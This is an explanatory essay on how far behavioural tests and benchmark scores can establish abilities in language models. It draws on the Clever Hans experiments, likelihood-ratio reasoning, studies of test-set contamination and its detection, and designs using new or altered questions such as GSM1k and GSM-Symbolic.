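# What behavioural tests can establish about concepts and capabilities in language models

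## From a test score to a claim about ability

A behavioural test gives a subject a task and scores its response, without looking at its inner workings. School exams work this way, and so do most tests of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions (items) with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The score only describes the answers, but most readers want to know whether the model has some further ability, such as doing arithmetic, drawing an inference or working out what another person believes. Inferring an ability from a score takes an argument, and that argument can be wrong, because a subject can score high without the ability or score low despite having it.

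The problem matters now because scores have risen so quickly. Between 2025 and 2026, models went from low scores to near the maximum on several hard benchmarks within about 14 to 18 months. Such a rise could come from greater ability or from better preparation for the particular test. It very likely comes from both, and the score does not show how much each contributed.

### What a model has read before the test

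A language model starts out as a large network of adjustable numbers, with no knowledge of any language. Developers feed it text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue text of nearly any kind. It may continue "17 × 24 =" correctly because it can multiply or because its training text contained that product many times, and the correct answer alone is not enough to tell which.

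A model trained only to predict text may well continue an exam question with another exam question. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, on answers that human or automated raters preferred, and on mathematics and programming problems for which a program can check each attempt and reward the correct ones.

The text used in the first stage of training includes a large part of the public web, along with books, scientific papers and computer code. Among this text are past exam papers with their marking schemes, textbooks with worked solutions, forum threads where students discuss recent exam questions, and journal articles that print psychological tests in full. Developers seldom publish a complete list of what they used, so outsiders often cannot tell whether it included a given question. Human candidates also see past papers, but none has read most of them, so people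 who set exams for humans never had to plan for a candidate who had.

### The horse that could do sums

Psychologists met a version of this problem long before computers. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes a horse in Berlin whose owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him much as one would teach a schoolchild, using a counting frame and rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping his forefoot. When a visitor asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10, and for the factors of 28 he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He also seemed to read German, tell the time, know the calendar and pick out the discordant note in a chord. Simple fraud was hard to believe because von Osten charged no fee and Hans would answer other people when his master was away.

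Some sceptics held that Hans had learned his answers by heart. Others said that von Osten signalled to him on purpose, with his hat or with a hand in the carrot pocket, and a few suggested body heat and thought-waves. In September 1904 thirteen men, among them a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to find out whether there was a trick. They each watched a different part of von Osten, such as his eyes or his right hand, and saw no signals. In their report of 12 September they denied any intentional signal, also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar", and asked for a serious investigation.

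Many people took this as official confirmation that the horse could think, and that reading persists. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay on her 2025 lecture, also writes that the 1904 study found the abilities genuine. But Stumpf protested at the time that the commission had left that question open.

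Pfungst, who worked under Stumpf, ran the decisive experiments that October and November. He began with questions whose answers nobody present knew. In one test, an assistant held up a numeral that only the horse could see. In another, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in Hans's ear, and Hans had to add the two. Pfungst alternated these with problems of the same kinds where the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or sulky horse.

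| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the numeral on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a named word among placards | 100% of 14 trials | 0% of 12 trials |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 trials | 3 of 31 trials |

So Hans needed something from the people around him. To find out which sense he was using, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of view. Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. The size of the blinders mattered. Von Osten had first insisted on smaller ones, and in 39 of the 108 trials with those, the experimenters could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans got 72% of these 39 trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which would have made it seem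 that Hans needed no visual signs.

Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. Anyone who asked Hans a question leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, which prompted the horse to start tapping. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly and the horse stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back and still get answers, although later accounts often put the cue in the face. Finally, Pfungst produced the behaviour at will. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but did not move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. These last trials are arguably the best evidence in the book because they identified what Hans was doing, whereas the earlier ones established that he could not add unaided.

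Hans's skill was still impressive, since he was picking up movements that a circus manager looking for tricks had missed. Researchers have applied the lesson less consistently than its fame suggests. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that he still received manuscripts to review in which the experimenter who set out the choices also watched the animal choose, with no safeguard against cueing.

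### The terms

Hans supplies examples for much of the vocabulary that people use in arguing about tests.

- A *capability* is reliable success at a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Hans had the capability of tapping out correct sums for a visible questioner who knew the answer.
- A *capacity* is the underlying ability that is supposed to explain the success. Addition was the capacity that von Osten claimed for Hans.
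- To possess a *concept* is to be able to apply an idea to new cases, for the right reason, and to combine it with other ideas. A child who learned "seven" with wooden blocks, and who has the concept, can also count out seven spoons and say that seven is one more than six.
- *Contamination* means that test questions or their answers reach a model before or during the test. A web page with last year's exam and its solutions, somewhere in the training text, is enough.
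- A *control condition* is a version of the test on which the capacity and a rival explanation predict different results, such as a sum that the questioner cannot know.
- *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A mathematics paper in difficult English partly measures reading.
- *Competence* is what a subject is able to do, and *performance* is what it shows on a given occasion. A pianist with cold hands plays below her competence.

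Much confusion comes from using "capability" and "capacity" interchangeably. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane et al., 2025) describes a convention that helps. When the behaviour fits an ability but the mechanism is unknown, animal researchers put "functional" before the ability's name. For example, adult meerkats injure prey before giving it to young pups, and do so less as the pups grow. Researchers can call this functional teaching without claiming that a meerkat has any idea what a pup knows. Rane and colleagues propose the same label for language models that pass tests of reasoning about other minds.

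### Rival explanations for a pass

A rival explanation is a way of producing the right answers without using the capacity under test. Hans, for example, used the movements of the questioner's head. For language models, the obvious rival explanation is that the test answers leaked into the training text. Another is that the model has seen many similar questions, even if it has never seen the exact one, and can piece together an answer from those. Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. Removing the exact test questions from the training text would not prevent it.

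Format cues are features of the test materials that happen to go along with the right answer, as when the correct option in a multiple-choice test tends to be the longest. They are easy to introduce by accident. Mitchell gives an example from infant psychology, a 2007 study in which babies watched a wooden shape struggle up a hill while one puppet pushed it to the top and another pushed it down. Afterwards nearly all the babies reached for the helper, and the experimenters concluded that infants prefer those who help. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber had bounced up and down at the top, but only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the babies preferred the hinderer, and when both scenes had a bounce, the babies split evenly. The original study's first author replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that the new films had made the climber's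 goal harder to see. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, then found no significant preference for the helper. That result is stronger evidence against the original claim than the bounce was, because it puts in doubt whether there was any preference to explain.

The remaining rival explanation for a high score is that it came from a process other than the claimed ability, one that works on the test items without leakage or flawed materials. Rane and colleagues describe a 1967 study in which chimpanzees saw a sample picture and had to choose the one that matched it. They scored above 90%, and it looked as though they had grasped the idea of "same". Further controls revealed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose when. These rules work as well as the idea of "same" on those pictures but would not help with a new one.

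### How much a pass is worth

A pass supports a capacity only so far as the rival explanations would have led to failure. Probability theory makes this exact with the likelihood ratio:

P(pass | capacity) / P(pass | rival)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a pass if the subject has the capacity, divided by the probability of a pass if the rival explanation is true. To get the odds that the subject has the capacity after a pass, multiply the odds from before the test by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

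Suppose a model with the capacity would pass a certain exam with probability 0.95. The exam is public, and a model that only draws on familiar material would pass with probability 0.80. The ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so someone who began at even odds should put the capacity at about 54% after a pass, only slightly above where they started. Now suppose the examiners rewrite the questions so that a model relying on familiar material would pass with probability 0.30. The ratio becomes 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and the same person should move to about 76%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the same score can be much stronger evidence on one exam than on another.

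The ratio also explains why thousands of spectators learned so little from Hans. A horse that can add and a horse that reads the questioner's head movements will both do well when the questioner knows the answer, so each new success had a ratio of about 1. The whispered sums were more informative because the questioner didn't know the answers. If a horse that can add would get 94% of them right, the rate Hans reached when the questioner knew the sum, and a head-reading horse would get 10% right by luck, then a single wrong answer favours head-reading by 0.90 to 0.06, or 15 to 1.

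The ratio compares the capacity with one named rival explanation at a time. An exam can rule out leakage without ruling out format cues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites the philosopher Julian Reiss for the general point that how well a hypothesis is supported depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how plausible those alternatives were. Combining evidence from several tests is also difficult, since two tests can share a weakness.

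Researchers and philosophers also disagree about what the starting odds should be. Morgan's Canon, an old rule of animal psychology, forbids crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Rane and colleagues recommend the rule to people who test language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers reject it as a general principle, because it is often unclear what makes a faculty "higher" and because simplicity favours a hypothesis only under particular background assumptions. A preference for simple explanations belongs in the starting odds, where it may be reasonable, but it cannot make a test more informative when both explanations predict a pass.

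### How much a failure is worth

For a failure the calculation runs the other way:

P(fail | capacity absent) / P(fail | capacity present)

Failures are hard to interpret when a task has auxiliary demands, which are things it requires besides the capacity under test, such as reading an image or writing a very long answer. If the answer has to run to many pages, a model without the capacity might fail with probability 0.90 and a model with it might still fail with probability 0.70. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.3, so a failure is very weak evidence that the model lacks the capacity. If a shorter answer lowers the second probability to 0.15, the ratio rises to 6.

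Researchers use this reasoning to set failures aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the long dispute over whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others, some researchers blamed negative results on poor experimental design and went on to design better experiments. That response can be right, but it can also protect a belief from any evidence. When Hans failed with questioners who did not know the answer, for example, his admirers said that the horse sensed their ignorance, lost respect for them and played the fool.

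Explaining away a failure therefore requires a control condition, just as accepting a pass does. In the blinder experiment, Hans wore the same blinders when the questioner stepped forward into view, and Pfungst recorded 89% correct in those trials. This makes it hard to blame Hans's failures on the blinders upsetting him, although he did strain and tear at his lines to see the questioner.

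## How leaked questions raise scores, and when leakage can be detected

People who distrust a high benchmark score usually suspect contamination first. Contamination can explain the score only if the questions reached the model and changed its answers. A question can appear once in the training data without improving the model's answer to it, while a leak that leaves hardly any trace can still raise the score a good deal.

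### How questions reach a model

Most benchmarks are public files, so people who gather web text for training can pick up both the files and pages that paraphrase their questions. Developers can filter out exact copies by searching the training text for long runs of matching words, but this misses paraphrases and translations. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Yao and colleagues in which further training on translations of English benchmarks raised scores on the English originals.

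Questions can also leak later, when developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Those examples may include benchmark questions by accident, or a developer can add them on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard. Training on similar but different questions is harder to classify. Students learn mathematics that way, so whether it counts as leakage probably depends on how narrow the training is.

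A model that can search the web during a test may find the questions posted online with their answers. Researchers call this search-time contamination. An audit of the training text would miss it, because the model gets the answers only during the test. Testers have to read the search logs to detect it or block the pages to prevent it.

### Training on the test on purpose

Outsiders cannot compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without the test questions, so researchers train small models of both kinds themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues used MATH, a benchmark whose test portion has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test portion into ordinary web text. For each number of copies, they trained separate models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).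 Each model then wrote out solutions to the problems, and a program checked the final answers.

With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those that had never been trained on the test. Near 100 copies, the scores jumped almost to the maximum. That threshold may not hold for commercial models. A hundred copies of the MATH test come to about 140 million tokens, which is 2% of the largest of these models' training text but would be only 0.0014% of a training text of 10 trillion tokens. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold for a very large model could be above or below 100.

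To find out what the models had learned, the experimenters reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Scores fell to about 0% in both cases. The models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics that they could use on a slightly different problem. But the clean models also scored about 0% on the altered problems, because models this small cannot do competition mathematics. So the experiment cannot show what a leak does to a model that can already solve some of the problems, as commercial models usually can.

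The leak showed up in the models' predictions at a much smaller dose than in their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the reference solutions and fitted a curve of a standard form:

L = E + C₀ · C^(−a)

Here L is the prediction error (the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token), C is the amount of computation spent on training, and C₀ and a are fitted constants. E is the floor that the error approaches as computation grows without limit. The estimated floor for clean training text was 3.594. Almost every model that had trained on even one copy of the test had an error below that, and at 316 copies the estimated floor was 0.035. If the curves continue as fitted, a single copy helped prediction more than any amount of extra clean training could. That is a big assumption to base on five small models. Still,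 one copy clearly changed the predictions, though it had no visible effect on the scores.

The gap between prediction and score makes sense if the models were reciting, because a model that recites has to reproduce the whole solution without an error. If it has a 0.99 probability of getting each token right, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token one only 2% of the time. Small improvements in prediction therefore barely raise the score until the model is nearly certain of every token.

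Recitation is also easily disrupted by randomness in how a model chooses its next token. At a temperature setting of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and higher settings add randomness. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of about 40, down to the level of clean models. The scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer fell only by a factor of about 2. Scores fell most on long solutions, as would be expected if each token is another chance to depart from the memorised text.

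### When the gain survives rewording

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) found gains that persisted after rewording, which at first sight contradicts the MATH result. Singh built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with one value missing. In a typical task, a program has to keep the records at or above a certain threshold, but the threshold is not given. The prompt lists 3, 5, 7 and 9 as options, gives a meaningless key, and explains that a private registry links the key to one of these numbers. The task doesn't reveal which one, so a model that has not seen the registry can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

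Singh then fine-tuned two models, with 7 billion and 31 billion parameters, on the registry entries for half of the tasks, and fine-tuned fresh copies on the entries for the other half. Each task could therefore be compared between a copy that had seen its entry and a copy that had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gains were 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tables and data fields were renamed. These gains are modest for entries that appeared 64 times in training, probably because Singh scaled down the fine-tuned changes before testing. Singh warns against reading them as estimates of the effect of ordinary web leakage.

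| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 34 to 344 million parameters | 7 and 31 billion parameters |
| Stage of the leak | First stage of training | Fine-tuning of an existing model |
| Leaked material | Problems with full written solutions | An arbitrary link between a key and a value |
| Kept when rewording | The numbers and the logic | The key and its value |
| Gain after rewording | None | 2.8 to 10.3 points |

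Any of these differences could have contributed, but what leaked probably matters most. A model that has only memorised a solution relies on the words before it as a cue, and rewording the problem removes that cue. In Singh's tasks the cue is the key, which stays the same in every version. If Singh had also changed the keys, the gain would have disappeared, because no values for the new keys had leaked. Model size could also matter if a larger model can recognise a reworded problem as one it has seen. Testing this would require leaking whole solutions to a 31-billion-parameter model and then rewording the problems.

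Real benchmark questions fall between these two cases. A question about where diplomats signed a particular treaty has to name the treaty, and the name is enough to bring back a leaked answer, so rewording alone is a weak check on factual questions. A long algebra problem contains fewer such cues, although a model might remember just the final number and produce it whenever the problem looks familiar. Changing the numbers catches more leakage than rewording does. "Testing with new and altered questions" describes this method.

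### What further training does to a leak

Leaked material can lose its effect as training goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Bordt and colleagues (2025) leaked multiple-choice questions to models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and found that enough further training on new text weakened the advantage and could even reverse it. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar pattern with written solutions when they extended training to as much as 16 times the usual length. Models with little or no contamination kept getting better at predicting the MATH solutions, while heavily contaminated models got worse because the new text diluted the leaked share. A few stray copies of test material early in a commercial model's training may therefore have very little effect.

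Fine-tuning can also make a model forget memorised answers. When the experimenters fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate set of practice problems, models that had been trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test got better at predicting its solutions, while those trained on more than 10 got worse. Yet on problems with changed numbers, prediction improved in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models apparently learned something general while forgetting the solutions they had memorised. A test score can therefore fall after fine-tuning even though the model has improved, and anyone unaware of the leak would probably mistake the drop for damage.

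The effect of a leak near the end of training has less time to fade. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned one version of a 7-billion-parameter model on clean practice material and another on the same material plus half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. The second version averaged 47% on those benchmarks, compared with 38% for the first. Predicting a leak's effect on a score therefore requires knowing when in training the leaked copies appeared, as well as how many there were.

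### Looking for traces

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to detect contamination. Most of them look for one of four traces.

The most direct way to detect leakage is to search the training text for long strings of words that also occur in the test. This requires access to the training text, which outsiders rarely have. Like filters, it also misses paraphrases, because they don't repeat the test's wording.

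Other methods use the probabilities that the model gives to the words of a question. A model tends to give higher probabilities to the words of a passage it has trained on. Min-K%, a well-known score, uses only the least probable words in a text, since an unfamiliar text usually contains a few very improbable ones. But a passage can also be easy to predict because it is written in a common style. In six of the comparisons in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), the seen and unseen passages came from different collections, and a program could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly from the text alone, without using the model. A detector that seems to find memorised text in such a comparison may only be recognising a type of text, such as news articles. Later experiments in the paper avoided this problem by splitting a single collection at random.

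A third method uses the order of the questions in the benchmark file. A model that wasn't trained on the file should give the original order about the same probability as a shuffled one. If it gives the original order a noticeably higher probability, the file was probably in its training data. Unlike most detectors, this test has a known false-alarm rate, but it only works if the leaked copy kept the order, so it would miss questions scattered across many forum threads.

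Finally, testers can hide part of a question, such as one of the wrong answer options, and ask the model to restore it. This needs no access to training text or probabilities, so anyone can try it on a commercial model. But some hidden parts are easy to guess, even for a model that has never seen the question.

According to Shihab and colleagues, a 2026 study by Zarzecki and colleagues tested leakage detectors on 25 models and found 201 of 335 results (60%) correct. Some of the errors were false alarms caused by comparing different kinds of text, and in other cases the samples were too small to support a conclusion.

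### An audit that flagged most of a benchmark

Reddy and Karmakar's March 2026 audit, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, shows how a leakage detector can raise false alarms. They examined 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, by giving six models two fill-in tasks. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

In one of these tasks, Reddy and Karmakar hid a long content word in each question and asked the model to supply it. The models restored the exact word 47% of the time on average. Reddy and Karmakar compare this with a chance rate of about 0.002%, the rate for picking words at random from a vocabulary. That baseline is too low, because a competent reader would use the rest of the question to work out the word. For example, anyone who has taken school biology can fill in "photosynthesis" in "Which pigment absorbs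 most of the light that a plant uses in ____?" without having seen the question. A model that never trained on MMLU would also restore many of the words, so the 47% should be compared with that model's rate. Testers could estimate that rate by running the same task on newly written questions in the same subjects. Without this estimate, they can't tell how many of the flags come from memory.

In the other task, the models had to restore a hidden wrong answer. The audit counted a match when at least half the words overlapped, and assumed a chance rate of 5%. But wrong answers often share most of their words with the options still in view. For example, if those are "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False", the fourth must be "False, True". Exact matches are better evidence because wrong answers are usually harder to guess word for word, and the models produced them 14% of the time. Some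 of these matches probably reflect memory, but this task needs the same control.

DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models, got no exact matches in either task but had the highest rate of partial matches, 77%. A scoring fault seems a more likely explanation than the "distributed" memory the audit proposes. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and if the scoring program counted the reasoning as part of the answer, it would find many overlapping words but never an exact match. The same fault would explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25% and the other five models scored between 53% and 83%.

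As further evidence, Reddy and Karmakar report that a web search found 13.8% of the questions together with their answers. This shows that the material is public, but not that any model learned from it. They also estimate that contamination adds 3 to 5 points to the scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by a fixed 0.4, not by comparing scores on leaked and clean questions.

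The audit also used GPT-4o to rewrite 100 questions so that each described its subject indirectly instead of naming it. Accuracy fell by 7 points on average, but the new versions are harder even for someone who has never seen the originals, because the reader must first work out what the question is about. The figures by subject are also doubtful. The average fall is 7.0 points when answers are grouped by model but 11.5 when they are grouped by subject, even though the subjects had nearly equal numbers of questions. Some of MMLU has very likely leaked, given how long it has been online, but this audit does not establish how much.

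### How much leakage a detector can miss

Detectors also miss real leaks. Shihab and colleagues worked out how large a leak has to be before a given detector will usually find it.

Suppose a detector gives every question a score, and the average score is higher for questions the model has seen. Let e be the detector's strength, defined as the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation among unseen questions. An auditor can learn little from one question's score, because the scores of seen and unseen questions overlap, but averaging over m questions shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of √m. If a share s of the questions has leaked, the average rises by s · e · √m of these smaller standard deviations.

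The auditor raises the alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. To keep false alarms to 5%, the threshold must lie 1.645 units above the clean average. To catch a leak 80% of the time, the leak must move the average a further 0.841 units beyond that. The two add up to 2.486, so the smallest share that the auditor can expect to detect is about:

s = 2.486 / (e√m)

Detectors are not very strong on real test questions. When Shihab and colleagues trained small models on four copies of each reading-comprehension question, the best detectors had strengths of about 0.5. For GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of 198 hard science questions, the formula then gives 2.486/(0.5 × 14.07), or about 35%, so about 70 questions would have to leak before the auditor could expect to notice. For a test of 5,000 items, the required share is 7%.

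| Detector strength (e) | 198 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 71% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 35% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 18% | 8% | 3.5% |

The formula assumes that the auditor knows the clean average exactly and that the scores follow a bell curve. Both assumptions make it overestimate how often small samples will catch a leak. Shihab and colleagues tested this in nine cases, each pairing a small model with a collection of Wikipedia or news passages. They had trained the model on half of the passages, so they knew which ones it had seen. The formula prescribed samples of 14 to 72 passages, which should have caught the leak 80% of the time but caught it only 1% to 74% of the time. It did better in another experiment, where it prescribed 208 to 371 questions. For small samples, they recommend simulating the whole audit on material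 that the model is known to have seen or not seen. In eight of the nine cases, this gave larger samples that caught the leak 79% to 92% of the time. In the ninth, the method did not produce a recommended size.

How well a detector works also depends on the form in which the questions leaked. In a further experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on 200 questions in different forms and compared it with a copy that had the same training without them. The detector separated the leaked questions from the others by 1.01 standard deviations when the model had seen exact copies, 0.70 when it had seen paraphrases, and 0.44 when it had seen copies with shuffled word order. It detected nothing when the model had seen only the answers. The conditions were not perfectly matched, since only 138 of the questions had an acceptable paraphrase, but the order of the results was the same in all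 five repetitions. Calibrating an audit on exact copies will therefore overestimate the chance of finding the other kinds of leak.

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a program rewards correct answers, makes detection harder still. Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on models that they had fine-tuned on leaked questions. Several distinguished the leaked questions from the others fairly well. After brief reinforcement learning, most of them did worse, because the models had become more confident on both leaked and unleaked questions and the gap in probabilities had narrowed. The benefit of the leak largely remained, with the models still scoring five to six points higher on average than models given the same training without the leak. When they instead leaked questions with step-by-step solutions to models that could already reason well, nearly all the detectors performed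 close to chance from the start. Developers of today's leading models use reinforcement learning heavily, so a detector that worked on models from a few years ago may not work on these.

### What "no contamination found" is worth

One can treat a clean result like any other test result and ask how probable it would be under each explanation:

P(no alarm | clean) / P(no alarm | leaked)

An auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate will get no alarm on a clean benchmark 95% of the time. Suppose the test has 198 questions, the detector has strength 0.5, and 35% of the questions have leaked. The auditor would then miss the leak 20% of the time, so getting no alarm is nearly 5 times as likely on a clean test as on the leaked one (0.95/0.20). That is decent evidence against a leak of that size. If only 7% of the questions have leaked, the auditor would miss the leak about 88% of the time and the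 ratio falls to 1.1, so getting no alarm is almost no evidence against the smaller leak. Yet 7% of this test is 14 questions, and if the model would otherwise have got them all wrong, the leak adds 7 points to its score, which can easily change the order of models on a leaderboard.

The calculation requires a value for e. To measure it, an auditor needs some questions that the model has certainly seen and others of the same kind that it has certainly not seen. Outsiders can rarely get either for a commercial model, so when their detector finds no leak, they cannot say how large a leak it would have caught. A developer could measure e by writing a few thousand new questions, mixing half of them into the training text, and running the detector on both halves after training.

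## Testing with new and altered questions

Testers can write questions that a model cannot have seen and check whether it still scores as well, instead of looking for traces of a leak. Researchers do this in four main ways, and each rules out a different rival explanation.

| Design | Example | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions of the same kind | New school problems about prices and distances | Recall of the exact questions | Practice on very similar questions |
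| Reworded or renumbered questions | An old problem with 80 blocks instead of 31 | Recall of the wording or of the final number | Recall of the solution steps |
| Counterfactual tasks | A letter puzzle in a reordered alphabet | Reliance on the usual convention | Practice with changed conventions |
| Problems nobody has solved | An open conjecture in number theory | Recall of a finished solution | Recombination of known methods |

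Rewording alone is the weakest of these checks because, as Singh found, a model can still use leaked facts to answer a reworded question. "How animal experiments test whether a subject has a concept" describes the transfer test, a related design that animal researchers use.

A lower score on altered questions does not prove that the model relied on the originals, because the altered questions may be harder for everyone. To allow for this, testers can give both versions to people as well and subtract the human drop from the model's:

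excess drop = (M₁ − M₂) − (H₁ − H₂)

Here M₁ and M₂ are the model's accuracy on the original and altered questions, and H₁ and H₂ are people's accuracy on the same questions. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 75% while people fall from 88% to 78%. The model drops 15 points and people drop 10, so the model's excess drop is 5 points. Few studies collect the human figures, and without them we can't tell how much of a drop like the one in Reddy and Karmakar's audit comes from the altered questions being harder.

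Even a large excess drop may have little to do with the capacity under test, because an alteration may be hard for a model for some reason that does not affect people. Drops are also hard to compare when one group scores near 100% on the originals, because its members may be able enough to keep that score when the questions get harder.

### Fresh school problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. GSM1k has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model. In one, a man has bought six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, and the model must work out the selling price per share.

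The researchers put most of their effort into making the two sets equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent one that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers threw out any problem where the answers disagreed. They also discarded some problems so that the answers in the two sets were similar in size. Finally, 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem from each group of five problems. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

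For the human comparison, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so there is no sign that the new problems are harder. The test was small, as the group solved only about 60 problems of each kind. It also measured speed, while the models' scores measure accuracy, so one cannot simply subtract the human result from the models' results.

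Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models from Mistral and Microsoft's Phi family scored lower on them at nearly every size. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, which it cannot have memorised. The strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

The strong models may have had cleaner training text, or they may have been good enough at arithmetic not to need leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

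Leakage probably doesn't explain all of the drops either. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. One of the models with the largest drops gave that text a fairly low probability, and one model family's scores hardly dropped even though its developers had found a few GSM8K questions in its training text. A developer can raise a benchmark score without any leak by training on problems of the same style, or by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

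### Old problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. In one question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, 62 toys in all, and the model has to say how many balls were in the tube. The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. In another version, they added an irrelevant detail to each question.

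| Model | Original 100 questions | New numbers and names (average) | Standard deviation across the 50 sets | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 3.6 | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.6 | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 77.4% |

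Most models did worse with new numbers and names, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying solution steps from their training data and could not reason logically. The paper drew much attention, and critics soon questioned its statistics.

Some of the drops could be due to chance. A model's score on the 100 original questions would have been a little different if those questions had contained other numbers, and the standard deviations in the table show roughly how different. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is 5.9 points above its average on the new sets, or 1.7 standard deviations, which can easily happen by chance. Phi-2's is 11.6 points above, or 3.3 standard deviations, which is hard to explain by chance.

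Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact, which made nearly all the drops look significant. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) allowed for chance in both scores and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. It also analysed groups of seven fairly independent models together and found weak evidence of a general decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point, but they accepted that the drops are not significant under the critique's assumptions.

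Two of those four significant results are probably errors in the original table. It gives the basic Gemma-7b and the version trained to follow instructions the same average and standard deviation on the new questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a result. The identical figures suggest that someone copied a row, which would explain why Gemma-7b appears to lose half its score and the basic Llama3-8b appears to gain 14 points.

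A later re-run supports this suspicion. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models, using a statistical method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. They found a significant decline in only 8, which did not include the basic Gemma-7b. This does challenge the original claim, as they argue, but a 5% false-alarm rate would produce only about one significant result in 20 by chance, so some of these small models very likely did get worse.

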